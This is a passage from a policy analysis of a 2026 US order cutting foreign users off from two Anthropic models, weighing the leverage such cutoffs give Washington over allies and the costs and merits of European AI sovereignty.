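Complaints about lost sales helped to end the encryption controls, and critics expect the same pressure to restrain AI cutoffs. Maldonado thinks prudent buyers will now split their work between suppliers and hesitate before building the best American models into critical operations. She also calls the June order a gift to Chinese developers, whose open models American authorities cannot recall. McGuire worried about investors. He said the large cloud companies are spending about $700 billion on data centres, which makes sense only if developers can keep releasing better models.

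These costs are real, but they build slowly and fall on companies rather than on the officials who sign the orders. American software firms complained about encryption restrictions for most of a decade before the government gave way. Foreign revenue did not prevent the June order, and the 18-day shutdown was too short to test how much business a long one would lose. A worldwide cutoff hits a developer's entire foreign market, but one aimed at a single small country would barely reduce its revenue. The prospect of lost sales therefore makes a long, broad cutoff less likely, but it doesn't make any cutoff harder to carry out.

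### Lawful users and adversaries

The June order took two models away from users around the world within hours. It worked because almost all those users were lawful customers of one company. A government that wants to deny an ally's hospitals, banks and ministries a closed American model can do so, and a few people with disguised accounts would make no practical difference. It cannot take away the open models those institutions might use instead, which seem to be roughly half a year behind on hacking. If it also wants Americans to keep their access, it needs to prepare a list of approved users or a block by country.

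The order was much less suited to its stated purpose of keeping dangerous abilities from adversaries. Anthropic already refused customers in China, so a ban on foreigners added little against people who were using resold accounts. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's account of the warning, the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. An order to an American developer would not affect the open models and would barely slow the resale. The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

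Switching a model off for everyone does stop resale and further copying while the shutdown lasts. At best, this gains time until open models catch up. AISI describes that interval as a window in which network defenders can use the best closed models to prepare, but the June order cut off their access to Mythos 5 too.

Gaining time may still be worthwhile. McGuire wants a long American lead over China so that Washington can write better rules at home without rushing. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how long a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Limiting chips and monitoring suspicious accounts more closely seem like better ways to lengthen the lead than banning foreign users, because they target the companies doing the copying and let lawful customers keep their access.

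Maldonado proposes that before restricting a closed American model, the government should have to show that open or foreign models cannot already do the same thing. Export regulations have a similar provision, under which BIS may relax a control when comparable goods are available abroad, but it applies item by item and was not designed for models that can produce almost any kind of information. According to Anthropic's evidence, the June order would have failed Maldonado's test, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could produce the same exploit.

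## Does control of leading AI models give one state power over its allies?

The United States can cut off lawful users in an allied country from a closed model within hours. This gives it power over the ally only if the ally's government gives something up to keep the model, such as a tax on American technology companies or a contract with a Chinese supplier. In June 2026 Washington made no known demand of any allied government, and Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. People who see the order as proof of American leverage are therefore relying on what the United States could do with the same power in a later dispute.

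### The argument for control in practice

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned in a speech in Vienna on 14 September 2026 that a trade partner could exploit dependence on foreign companies' AI models in negotiations over tariffs or digital taxes. Within a few years, she said, AI will screen goods at borders, choose tax returns for audit, dispatch trains, monitor hospital patients and clear bank payments. If a foreign supplier withdrew access or changed its terms, the effect "would then reach every sector at once", according to Stan's *Lagarde* (2026).

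The partner might never need to carry out the threat. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a November opinion article in the German newspaper taz, argues that the threat alone would narrow Europe's choices in foreign and trade policy. A government might quietly drop a tax before anyone mentioned AI, and outsiders would have trouble finding out why. In an interview with Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, imagines a dominant power that wants an ally's land, a military base or a resource. He says a country with no economic leverage could do very little about it.

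On this view, the foreign state has de facto control because the ally's ministers have to consider its wishes whenever they make a decision it cares about, even though it has no legal authority over them. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, expect Europe to become a vassal that writes rules for a technology someone else can ration. They quote an action plan of 7 July in which the European Commission warns that Europe could remain a user of foreign systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

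Most of this describes how much a cutoff could hurt an ally. Whether the ally would give in depends on how much value it loses, how long it needs to replace the system, how much the cutoff harms the state that orders it, and whether that state can single out a target.

### Putting a figure on the loss

A simple formula covers the ally's side:

loss = (daily value of the lost system − daily value of the best substitute) × days + switching cost

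An imaginary European country loses access to the best American model for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline. In a separate, much worse dispute, it loses access to all American models and cloud services for six months. The figures below are invented.

| Invented figures | Best model, 18 days | All American models and cloud, six months |
|---|---|---|
| Daily value of the lost system | €20 million | €200 million |
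| Daily value of the best substitute | €18 million | €80 million |
| Days | 18 | 182 |
| Switching cost | €10 million | €5 billion |
| Loss | €46 million | €26.8 billion |

In the 18-day case, users fall back on a slightly weaker American model. They lose €2 million a day, and the country also pays €10 million to adjust and retest its software. The loss in the six-month case is almost 600 times as large. The longer duration explains only about a tenfold increase, and the rest comes from using a poor substitute and moving whole organisations to another cloud.

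Ministers facing a threat would also consider how likely the other side is to carry it out. If they put the chance of the six-month cutoff at one in ten, avoiding it would be worth about €2.7 billion to them, and they might drop a digital tax that raised less. The 18-day cutoff would cost €46 million even if it were certain, which is too little to change a country's trade policy.

Preparation makes a large difference. If the imaginary country had tested backups worth €150 million a day and had cut its switching cost to €1 billion, the six-month loss would fall to €10.1 billion. *Europe Doesn't Need to Decouple From US Tech* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) similarly asks whether Europe needs to stop using American technology or only to know that it can.

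The formula simplifies by treating the daily gap as constant, although a substitute is useless until someone installs it and usually improves afterwards. It also leaves out losses that are hard to value in money, such as deaths in a hospital or territory in a war.

The power a state gains by threatening to cut off an ally's access to AI models depends on how much the ally's ministers expect to lose, so a government that overestimates its loss gives the other side leverage it would not otherwise have. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Caffarra (2026) criticizes Europe 2031, a scenario in which Europe declines after losing access to frontier models. She mainly objects to the idea that Europe should accept almost any terms for access, including energy and permitting incentives for the big American cloud companies.

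### What a cutoff costs the state that orders it

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls those fears overblown. He sees the June order as a knee-jerk response to a reported jailbreak. He argues that the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them.

In the trade deal of July 2025, the EU promised under threat of tariffs to buy $750 billion of American energy and invest $600 billion in the United States. *Europe's Trump Cards* (Sigl-Glöckner, 2026) treats these figures as an apparent demonstration of American leverage. Washington got the promises without switching off any AI model. Control of AI adds to the pressure it can already apply, but a president would have to prefer it to tariffs before using it.

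Reiners's argument is strongest for a long cutoff of the whole EU and much weaker for a cutoff of one small country that buys little from American companies. A small ally is therefore more exposed on its own than in a bloc that would retaliate together. Lagarde's phrase about a change in terms also covers forms of pressure that would cost the United States less than a shutdown. For example, Washington could withhold the newest models from a country for a few months while letting companies keep selling it the old ones.

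The United States can close a model to all foreigners, as it did in June, and choose its target later by deciding who regains access. Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to attach conditions to renewed access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates accepted such limits as part of an AI partnership with Washington.

Early in July, after the controls on both Anthropic models had ended, the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The EU was also preparing for a technology dialogue with Washington, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". He was publicly refusing the kind of bargain Lagarde fears, but the EU had a usable alternative at the time. That alternative was also American,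 so it would not have helped against an order covering every US developer.

### GPS, a Swiss bank and the war in Ukraine

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski say the possibility of denial was enough to make others build their own satellite navigation systems. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe went ahead with Galileo despite American promises. Chavez points out that Washington pledged to keep the civilian signal available worldwide and in 2007 committed to building its future satellites without the ability to degrade it.

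The GPS case is better evidence that allies will pay for an alternative than that they will obey. Washington never cut Europe off from GPS, but Europe still paid for a substitute, Galileo. Galileo began its first services only in December 2016, more than 16 years after the United States stopped deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals. An ally that decided to stop relying on GPS during a dispute would not have had a substitute in time. A fallback for AI is much quicker to arrange because good open-weight models already exist. But a navigation system can do its job for decades, while a model that matches the frontier today will lag it within a year.

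The Swiss bank MBaer gave way to a US measure that had not yet taken effect. On 26 February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for MBaer. Foreign banks use these accounts to make payments in dollars, so MBaer would have lost its access to the currency. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order to close and went into liquidation, which the law firm Willkie (2026) says was a response to the American threat.

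MBaer was already facing closure, though. FINMA (2026), the Swiss financial regulator, had withdrawn the bank's licence and ordered it into liquidation three weeks earlier, and only the appeal was holding up the order. FINMA had found that the bank helped clients get around asset freezes and that 98% of its most recent inflows came from high-risk clients. The Swiss authorities wanted the bank closed, so Washington did not force an ally to act against its will.

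The MBaer case shows how well a threat can work when all the conditions for leverage are met. The bank had no substitute for dollars. It had just over 60 employees and client assets of 4.9 billion Swiss francs, so cutting it off would have done the United States almost no harm, and the proposal named only MBaer. A threat to withdraw a language model from one European bank would also have a single target and do the United States almost no harm, but the bank could switch to another model.

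Ukraine, a US partner but not a treaty ally, is the clearest precedent for using a cutoff to change a government's policy. On 5 March 2025, shortly after halting arms deliveries, Washington restricted the intelligence it shared with Kyiv (Kyiv Independent, *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*, 2025). US officials said a row between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky in the Oval Office had prompted both decisions. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, said that if the two sides could "nail down these negotiations", the president would "take a hard look at lifting this pause" (GZERO Media, *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine*).

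GZERO Media noted that the loss of intelligence would affect the battlefield at once, unlike the halt in arms. Ukrainian forces had been using American coordinates to aim long-range weapons. An officer fighting in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had seized the previous August, told the Daily Herald that he last received coordinates on 3 March. Russian forces retook about 110 square miles there between the Oval Office row and talks in Jeddah on 11 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk*. Meduza's *‘Especially problematic’* (2025) takes its title from how soldiers described the lack of American intelligence to *The New York Times*. The pause was probably one of several causes of the retreat, since Russia had already brought in North Korean troops.

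Less than a week after the intelligence cutoff, Ukraine said in Jeddah that it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to restore intelligence and military aid immediately. Nobody can separate the effect of the intelligence cutoff from that of the arms halt, and Kyiv may have seen some advantage in accepting a proposal that Russia might refuse. Even so, an American official had publicly named a condition, and the Ukrainian government moved towards it within days.

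A language model would give Washington that much leverage only if the ally were losing something every day that it could not get back, as Ukraine was losing territory. Few users of AI in peacetime are in that position.

Most evidence that pressure has already changed EU policy comes from the enforcement of digital law. Alberto Alemanno, a law professor at HEC Paris, says in IEP Bocconi's *Alberto Alemanno* (2026) that Trump's return to office had an immediate "chilling effect" on the Commission departments that police large technology companies. He says the institutions have tactically delayed a decision in a major Google case. Companies and business groups also lobbied for this. Alemanno thinks the Democrats' victory in the November midterms has weakened the administration's hold. The elections did not change who can send an export-control letter, so if he is right, Europe was reacting to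 the president's general political strength, and AI was at most a small part of it.

### What allies can withhold

Sigl-Glöckner distinguishes size from leverage. A country cannot threaten anyone with its large GDP, she writes, but it can close its market or withhold products that the other side needs.

The product people mention most often is the lithography machine. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, including the chips American developers use to train their models. If ASML stopped delivering these machines, chipmakers could not expand as planned. If it also stopped servicing installed machines, production would suffer much sooner.

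An embargo on ASML's machines would still be an awkward way for Europe to put pressure on the United States. Many of the machines are at TSMC in Taiwan, so an embargo would hurt Taiwan first and then everyone who buys its chips, including Europeans. The Dutch government, which issues the export licences, would have to accept heavy losses at the country's most valuable company, perhaps to help another member state. ASML also relies on American suppliers, and a factory in San Diego makes the light source for its most advanced machines, so Washington could retaliate against an embargo. An American order can take a model offline in an evening, while a halt in deliveries would take many months to limit American computing power. An embargo is therefore better suited to deterring a long cutoff of AI models than to ending a short one.

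Europe could act faster by closing part of its market. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, the EU can restrict a foreign country's trade in services and its companies' access to public contracts once a qualified majority of member states agrees that coercion has taken place. Using it against American cloud and AI companies would also hurt Europe, which would be cutting off the services it was trying to keep.

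Trump claimed that Europe could not retaliate against his tariffs because "We are the pot of gold", meaning that the United States can always raise the stakes to a level where Europe loses more. *Brussels hold’em* (2025), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that Europe should respond by demonstrating "mutual asymmetric dependency", in which each side relies on the other for different things and neither can escalate safely. This is a sensible description of the EU and the United States as whole economies, but it depends on the EU's governments acting together, which a small ally outside the bloc cannot count on.

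In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht advises these countries to contribute something so valuable to an AI power that it would lose too much by exploiting their dependence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests some candidates. Europe, Japan and South Korea are strong in manufacturing, robotics and semiconductors, and their factories produce the operational data that industrial AI needs. These strengths may become leverage, but at present an American developer could lose access to European factory data without any interruption to its service.

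### Do customers leave?

The need for foreign customers did not prevent the June order, but there is some evidence that Washington responds when it may lose a market. In 2025 the administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, arguing that the restrictions would only hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. Reiners cites this as a sign that officials understand the danger of pushing buyers towards other suppliers.

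Five days after the June order, French and German economy and digital ministers called for rapid work on technological sovereignty at the opening of the VivaTech conference in Paris (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). Woodward and Rogoyski say theories of economic coercion predict this response, since "coercion invites exit" and repeated coercion speeds it up, leaving a state that often uses its leverage with less of it.

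European businesses, however, have so far kept adopting American AI. The share of euro-area workers who use AI at work has doubled since 2024, to over half, Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, said on 4 December, according to CNA's *AI adoption could boost euro zone productivity sharply, ECB's Vujcic says* (2026). According to the taz article, which is critical of the trend, Claude and ChatGPT are becoming standard in many European companies despite the June shutdown. Vujčić wants faster adoption, because ECB staff estimate that it could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He accepts that Europe could lose access and wants it to build its own infrastructure at the same time. The 18-day cutoff therefore seems to have changed official plans more than companies' purchases, and nobody yet knows what effect a second one would have.

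### Which uses are critical today

Vujčić's figures can be used to estimate roughly what the euro area would lose now. The typical AI user saves about three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time, according to Vesti.bg's *ЕЦБ предупреждава* (2026), a Bulgarian report of the same speech. If half of all workers save that much, the average saving across the workforce is about an hour and a half a week, or 4% of working time. Losing every AI tool at once would be a serious economic shock. An American cutoff would be a smaller one because European and open models would remain, and most of those workers could finish their tasks without any AI.

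According to the same report, nearly nine in ten large euro-area banks use generative AI, but their payments would not necessarily stop without it. Lagarde predicts that AI will clear payments, dispatch trains and monitor patients within a few years. If she is right, a threat to withdraw models will carry much more weight.

Network defence, which Anthropic's partners used Mythos 5 for, is the strongest case today, because each day without access does more harm to defenders when attackers still have strong models. But Woodward and Rogoyski say that much defensive work, including sorting through logs, deciding which flaws to repair first and reviewing code, does not need the best model. They call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate" because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A cutoff would hurt a national cybersecurity agency searching for new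 flaws more than a hospital that is behind on its software updates.

Cloud services are already critical, and few organisations have a complete backup ready to run elsewhere. The argument that the United States has leverage over its allies is therefore stronger for cloud services than for AI models, although politicians cite the June order more often. Armed forces that depend on American intelligence are exposed as Ukraine was, whether or not they use a language model.

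For many other users, the best substitute is still their own staff. Doctors in Lyon can write discharge letters by hand because they did so until recently. But the taz article describes AI agents moving into customer service, personnel and legal departments. If an organisation cuts the jobs that agents take over, it cannot quickly bring those people back, and how good its substitute is will depend on which other models it can run.

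## What are the arguments for and against AI sovereignty in allied countries?

An ally can reduce the harm of a cutoff by keeping a substitute ready, but someone has to pay for the substitute and accept its weaknesses. Few people in the debate want a country to make everything itself, from chips to chatbots. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) call full self-sufficiency impossible for most countries. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates, but adds that countries need not therefore depend on the United States or China. The dispute is mostly about how much control is worth paying for, and at which layer.

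### Keeping essential services running

Supporters argue that hospitals, tax offices and power grids may come to rely on a service a foreign government can stop. Song and colleagues are wary of most sovereignty projects, but even they want governments to keep enough computing power at home for health care and national security. A committee of the House of Commons warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a financial crisis could also interrupt access, because AI developers have taken on investment and debt far ahead of their earnings. They also point out that the US government follows similar advice. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells American national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers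 and keep control of their own systems.

Critics reply that a country pays for a fallback every year and may never use it. Its value depends on how likely a long cutoff is. In the invented example of a six-month loss of all American models and cloud services, good preparation saved €16.7 billion. Preparation costing €500 million a year would pay for itself if the chance of such a cutoff were above 3% a year. The 18-day loss of one model would cost far too little to justify the same spending.

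A smaller fallback is easier to justify. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. That would protect the most essential services and leave ordinary companies to make their own arrangements.

### Access for network defenders

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested how far public models could get in a simulated attack on a company. Woodward and Rogoyski report that over 18 months the best models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and that a full attempt cost about £65. AI also helps defenders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the widely used database program SQLite, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

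A country can therefore lose the best models for defence while its attackers keep models that are nearly as good. In the week of the June order, New Zealand's national cyber agency had just received special access to Mythos, according to B2B News' *The kill switch is real*.

The case for AI sovereignty doesn't mean that New Zealand should build its own equivalent of Mythos. Any model a mid-sized ally could afford would trail the frontier, and Woodward and Rogoyski call such a model "a floor, not parity". Christakis disputes a stronger claim he heard after the order, that Europe is better off without these models. He argues that European banks and hospitals need them to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. That need is a good reason to seek dependable access to the best models, with an open model in reserve for routine work, but a weak reason to found a national laboratory.

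### Income, skills and bargaining power

Supporters also hope to keep money and skilled people at home. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, told Birchall (2026) in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that he wants Europe to create critical technologies rather than just buy them. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that AI specialists will keep moving to the countries with the most advanced infrastructure, and want governments to give these specialists reasons to stay.

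Much of the money spent on a domestic frontier model would still go abroad, because chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of the development cost and a European laboratory would import most of them. Song and colleagues think most countries would earn far more by using AI widely than by competing to train the best models. A hospital that hires engineers to run an open model also keeps skills and patient data in the country, without anyone training a new one.

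The bargaining argument for sovereignty is that a country with a working substitute for foreign AI has less to lose from a threat to cut off access. Song and colleagues go further and advise countries to become indispensable somewhere in the AI supply chain, for example in specialised data, energy or talent. A weaker copy of an American chatbot would give other countries little reason to depend on the country that built it, and it would improve the government's bargaining position only if ministries and companies could switch to it.

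### Languages, values and law

A government may also want systems that suit its language, customs and law. Switzerland trained Apertus, an open model, from scratch. It performs below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model beat Meta's Llama Scout at that task, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million dollars, which a small country can afford.

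Critics can answer that a state doesn't need to own a model to regulate it, since the EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers who sell in Europe. But a law can't make a company care much about Romansh or Latvian, while public money can fund models that serve those languages. Serving smaller languages seems the least controversial case for a national model, partly because such a model can be useful without matching the most capable ones.

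### Where the dependence goes

The most cited evidence against sovereignty projects comes from the *Sovereign AI Index*, which Chavez and two colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published in April 2026. It counts projects outside the United States and China that meet three conditions. A government must back the project with both a formal commitment, such as a law or contract, and a real contribution, such as money, land or computing time. The project must serve national security, the economy or the country's culture. And it must build or provide substantial computing infrastructure, models or datasets. Where budgets were public, the government had to contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. The index excludes contracts that only bought access to a commercial model.

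CNAS concludes in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that building a national data centre to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". The report covers 184 projects, with data to June. It found that 63% had a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those involved an American company, or about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplied chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The first edition covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, Chavez writes in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. About 70% of the infrastructure and model projects in that edition had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one.

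These figures measure how common American technology is, not how easily Washington could switch a project off. CNAS counts as a partner any company whose technology the project critically depends on, even without a formal agreement. Its index lists American partners for both Adastra2 and Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud. A French public computing centre runs Adastra2, a €25 million extension of a French supercomputer, on AMD chips. The American company Oracle operates the Abu Dhabi cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. An order to Oracle could stop the service in Abu Dhabi, while an order to AMD would leave the French machine running until it needed repairs or updates.

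CNAS is right that sovereignty shifts a country's dependence rather than ending it, but the new dependence may be much safer than the old one. Access to a foreign API can be cut off within hours, whereas losing foreign hardware suppliers would take years to seriously affect a country that runs AI on its own machines. A country gains far less by paying an American company to run a local cloud.

Sovereign models have a similar weakness. Of the 25 projects that disclosed which existing model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. Those governments can keep the Llama weights they have, but Meta doesn't have to publish a successor. Chavez notes that Meta's AI chief called its newer Muse Spark unsuitable for open release in its present form. More countries now train models from scratch, partly because they fear losing foreign suppliers, and these make up about 40% of the model projects in the index.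 Two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's size.

The index is limited because a project with no disclosed foreign partner may still use foreign technology, and because CNAS combines announced budgets with money that governments have already spent. Even so, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total, which suggests that many other governments spend less on sovereignty than their rhetoric implies.

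### What European businesses say and do

Companies also object that sovereign AI may be worse. In his foreword to Song and colleagues' paper, Tony Blair calls failing to use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, the German software company SAP wrote in June that fully localised infrastructure might be neither feasible nor desirable, and that European firms should adopt AI as quickly as they realistically can.

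Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, told Raconteur that such firms have a point. He also gave the supporters' reply that European suppliers need customers to grow, and that growth would make them cheaper and better. The cloud market is a discouraging precedent because European providers lost market share there even as their revenue grew.

Many German managers share the worry. The research institute ZEW surveyed about 1,100 German companies in September 2025. ZEW's *Digital Sovereignty* reports that they felt especially dependent on non-European suppliers for software and generative AI, more so than in 2021 or 2024. In the information economy, 74% of large firms and 60% of the smallest felt highly dependent, according to Euro Security's *Companies see digital sovereignty dwindling* (2025).

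Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, has more detailed figures. Its members sell technology, so they stand to gain when it calls for more public investment. For its yearly cloud report it surveyed 603 companies with at least 20 employees in April and May 2026, before the Anthropic shutdown. PCtipp's *Deutsche Wirtschaft immer skeptischer gegenüber ausländischen Cloud-Anbietern* gives the results by the provider's home:

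| Provider's home | Firms that use such a cloud | Firms that would prefer one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 71% | 8% |
| Germany | 53% | 91% |
| EU | 45% | 68% |

A perceived lack of alternatives and a reluctance to accept drawbacks explain the gap. About 43% of the firms saw no European equivalent to the American providers. The share willing to accept some drawback to have their data processed only in Germany and shielded from foreign access rose from 27% to 37% in a year, but 58% would accept none. Only 12% would pay 10 to 20% more, according to dpa's *Bitkom-Studie*.

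The pattern is the same for AI. In September, Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) reported that 57% of German companies used AI, almost three times as many as two years before, and Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) found that American providers were extending their lead. By November, Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026) found that American providers were losing favour and that 96% of firms said they would prefer German AI. But IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026) reported that 64% would accept no disadvantage to get it.

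Another Bitkom survey, of 602 companies, found that the share worried about dependence on American technology rose from 38% in 2024 to 73%. On average, the firms estimated they could survive for 16 months without digital imports, according to etailment's *Digitalimporte* (2026). That looks optimistic, because digital imports include cloud services, which would stop much sooner, as well as laptops and chips, which keep working for years.

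Other surveys are more worrying, though the companies behind them sell help with the problem. Capgemini, a consultancy, surveyed executives at 1,300 large organisations in 11 countries. Nearly half said that replacing a critical provider would take three months to a year, according to CNA's *Boards prepare for digital infrastructure shocks, survey says*. ITPro's *Is full digital sovereignty achievable?* adds that 36% would need more than a year and one in ten had no viable alternative.

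IBM reported that 94% of the companies it surveyed had faced a digital sovereignty problem in the past three years, but its broad definition included incorrect answers from an AI system. A more useful finding in Help Net Security's *Digital sovereignty leaves enterprises chasing their own audit trails* (2026) is that only 33% could fully show, during their worst incident, that they could replace a provider and stay in business. A survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, which Birchall cites, found that 43% of organisations still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run AI.

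Large companies' actions are less one-sided than their answers to pollsters. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones, and Renault works with models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. If a government cuts off one supplier, these companies can turn to others, although a spare model helps only if the company has tested it on the work in question. Thales and Telefónica signed agreements with Google in May to offer sovereign clouds in Germany and Spain. These might reassure customers about where their data is, but Google could still receive an order from the American government.

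### Duplication and protectionism

Woodward and Rogoyski treat Galileo and the other rivals to GPS as a warning about waste. Similar duplication is happening with language models. Switzerland has Apertus, Spain has ALIA, Italy has Minerva, Germany has SOOFI, and the EU is backing OpenEuroLLM. Each is a separate effort to train a model from scratch, and CNAS says every such model lags far behind the frontier.

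Allied countries can reduce duplication between their AI projects by pooling money, as European states already do for supercomputers through a joint programme called EuroHPC. They can also share models, which is easier than sharing satellites. Of the 50 model projects in the first edition of the CNAS index, 43 had released their weights in some open form or had promised to, so a Spanish hospital could run a Swiss model without the Swiss government's permission. The remaining duplication is wasteful mainly when governments pay for several similarly mediocre general-purpose models. Separate work on different languages is easier to justify.

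The charge of protectionism is harder to dismiss, because some of the most vocal supporters of sovereignty would profit from it. The chief executive of UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company that competes with large American providers, told Birchall that sovereignty had become a question of business continuity. He may well be right, but his company would also gain customers. American companies have a commercial interest too. They now sell what Song and colleagues call "sovereignty as a service", localised clouds and hardware that can make customers more dependent while appearing to make them independent.

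One way to tell whether a rule protects services or suppliers is to ask what would happen during a cutoff. If the contract-review application in Lyon calls an American API, favouring it because its owner is French does nothing for the lawyer. Requiring a tested replacement would help even if the first supplier was American. Meyers thinks fears of a "buy European" mandate are somewhat overstated, since the EU's proposed cloud and AI law would directly affect only public buyers and would let most foreign companies keep supplying them if they showed that European interests were protected.

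### Where the main institutions stand

| | View of the dependence | What they want done |
|---|---|---|
| Commission officials (Virkkunen, Regnier) | Nobody should hold a kill switch over critical systems, and the June order showed why Europe needs more control | Strengthen European technology; restrictions on dangerous models should not discriminate against partners |
| Tony Blair Institute (Song and colleagues) | Unavoidable, and isolation would be worse | Secure access to frontier models, use them widely and keep a fallback for critical services |
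| Christakis | Real, and shared by countries well beyond Europe | Keep using the best models and agree better procedures for restricting them |
| Chavez | No country can remove it, and European ownership gives limited protection | Washington should make access predictable and help allies build their own capacity with American technology |
| Woodward and Rogoyski | A security risk that grows as models improve | Use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, keep an open model at home and test the switch |

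These positions are closer than the public debate suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski agree with the Tony Blair Institute that most countries should not try to train frontier models. In another paper, the institute urges Britain, Japan and European countries to back open-source AI instead. Chavez and his CNAS colleagues accept that even America's closest allies will refuse to rely entirely on American technology, and they tell Washington not to expect them to.

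Chavez differs most from Woodward and Rogoyski over how far to trust the United States. He hopes that more reliable access will calm the fears behind sovereign AI, and his advice aims to keep allies buying American. But those fears predate the June order. Four months earlier, CNAS (2026) described many countries as hedging against the chance that Washington would change the rules or use their dependence against them. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees, but they think such assurances are never fully credible, so they insist on a fallback that the country can run itself.

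Their fallback has a political weakness, which they acknowledge. In July, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If it persuaded its allies to adopt the same restrictions, a country that relied on American closed models and kept a Chinese open one in reserve could lose access to both because of US decisions.

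## Could Europe train its own frontier models, or run open ones instead?

An American order to a developer could not reach a frontier model trained and run in Europe, and the model's users could avoid the argument over Chinese weights. No European laboratory has such a model. Building one would take billions of dollars, and each successor would take billions more. Running somebody else's open model costs a small fraction of that, but Europe then has to wait for whatever the developer publishes next.

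### The price of a frontier model

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run as the price of the electricity plus a share of the price of the chips, based on how much of their working life the final run uses up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, on this measure, the cost of a frontier run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. If the trend holds, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

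The final training run is only part of the cost of a model. A laboratory also pays for failed experiments and for scarce researchers, who account for a quarter to half of development costs. Estimates for whole training programmes in 2026 are in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections for late 2027 range from one to three billion dollars per model.

A laboratory also needs a computing cluster before it can train a frontier model. In 2026 a typical frontier cluster has about 100,000 chips, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. The chips lose value quickly as faster ones appear, and the power supply and cooling can take years to build.

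Spending may not keep rising so steeply. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski think power, capital and data are replacing chip supply as the main limits. A latecomer benefits a little from slower growth but still has to pay more for each new model.

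Better algorithms help a latecomer more. They halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same performance takes an eighth of the computing. If an American laboratory spends $800 million on computing for a model today, a European one could match that model two years later for about $100 million, or less if chips also became cheaper. To do so, it would need to learn the better methods, some of which the leading laboratories keep secret, and the Americans would by then be two years further on.

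Europe can afford to train a model about as capable as earlier frontier models. Such a model may be good enough for discharge letters or contract review but not for network defence.

### Europe's machines beside America's

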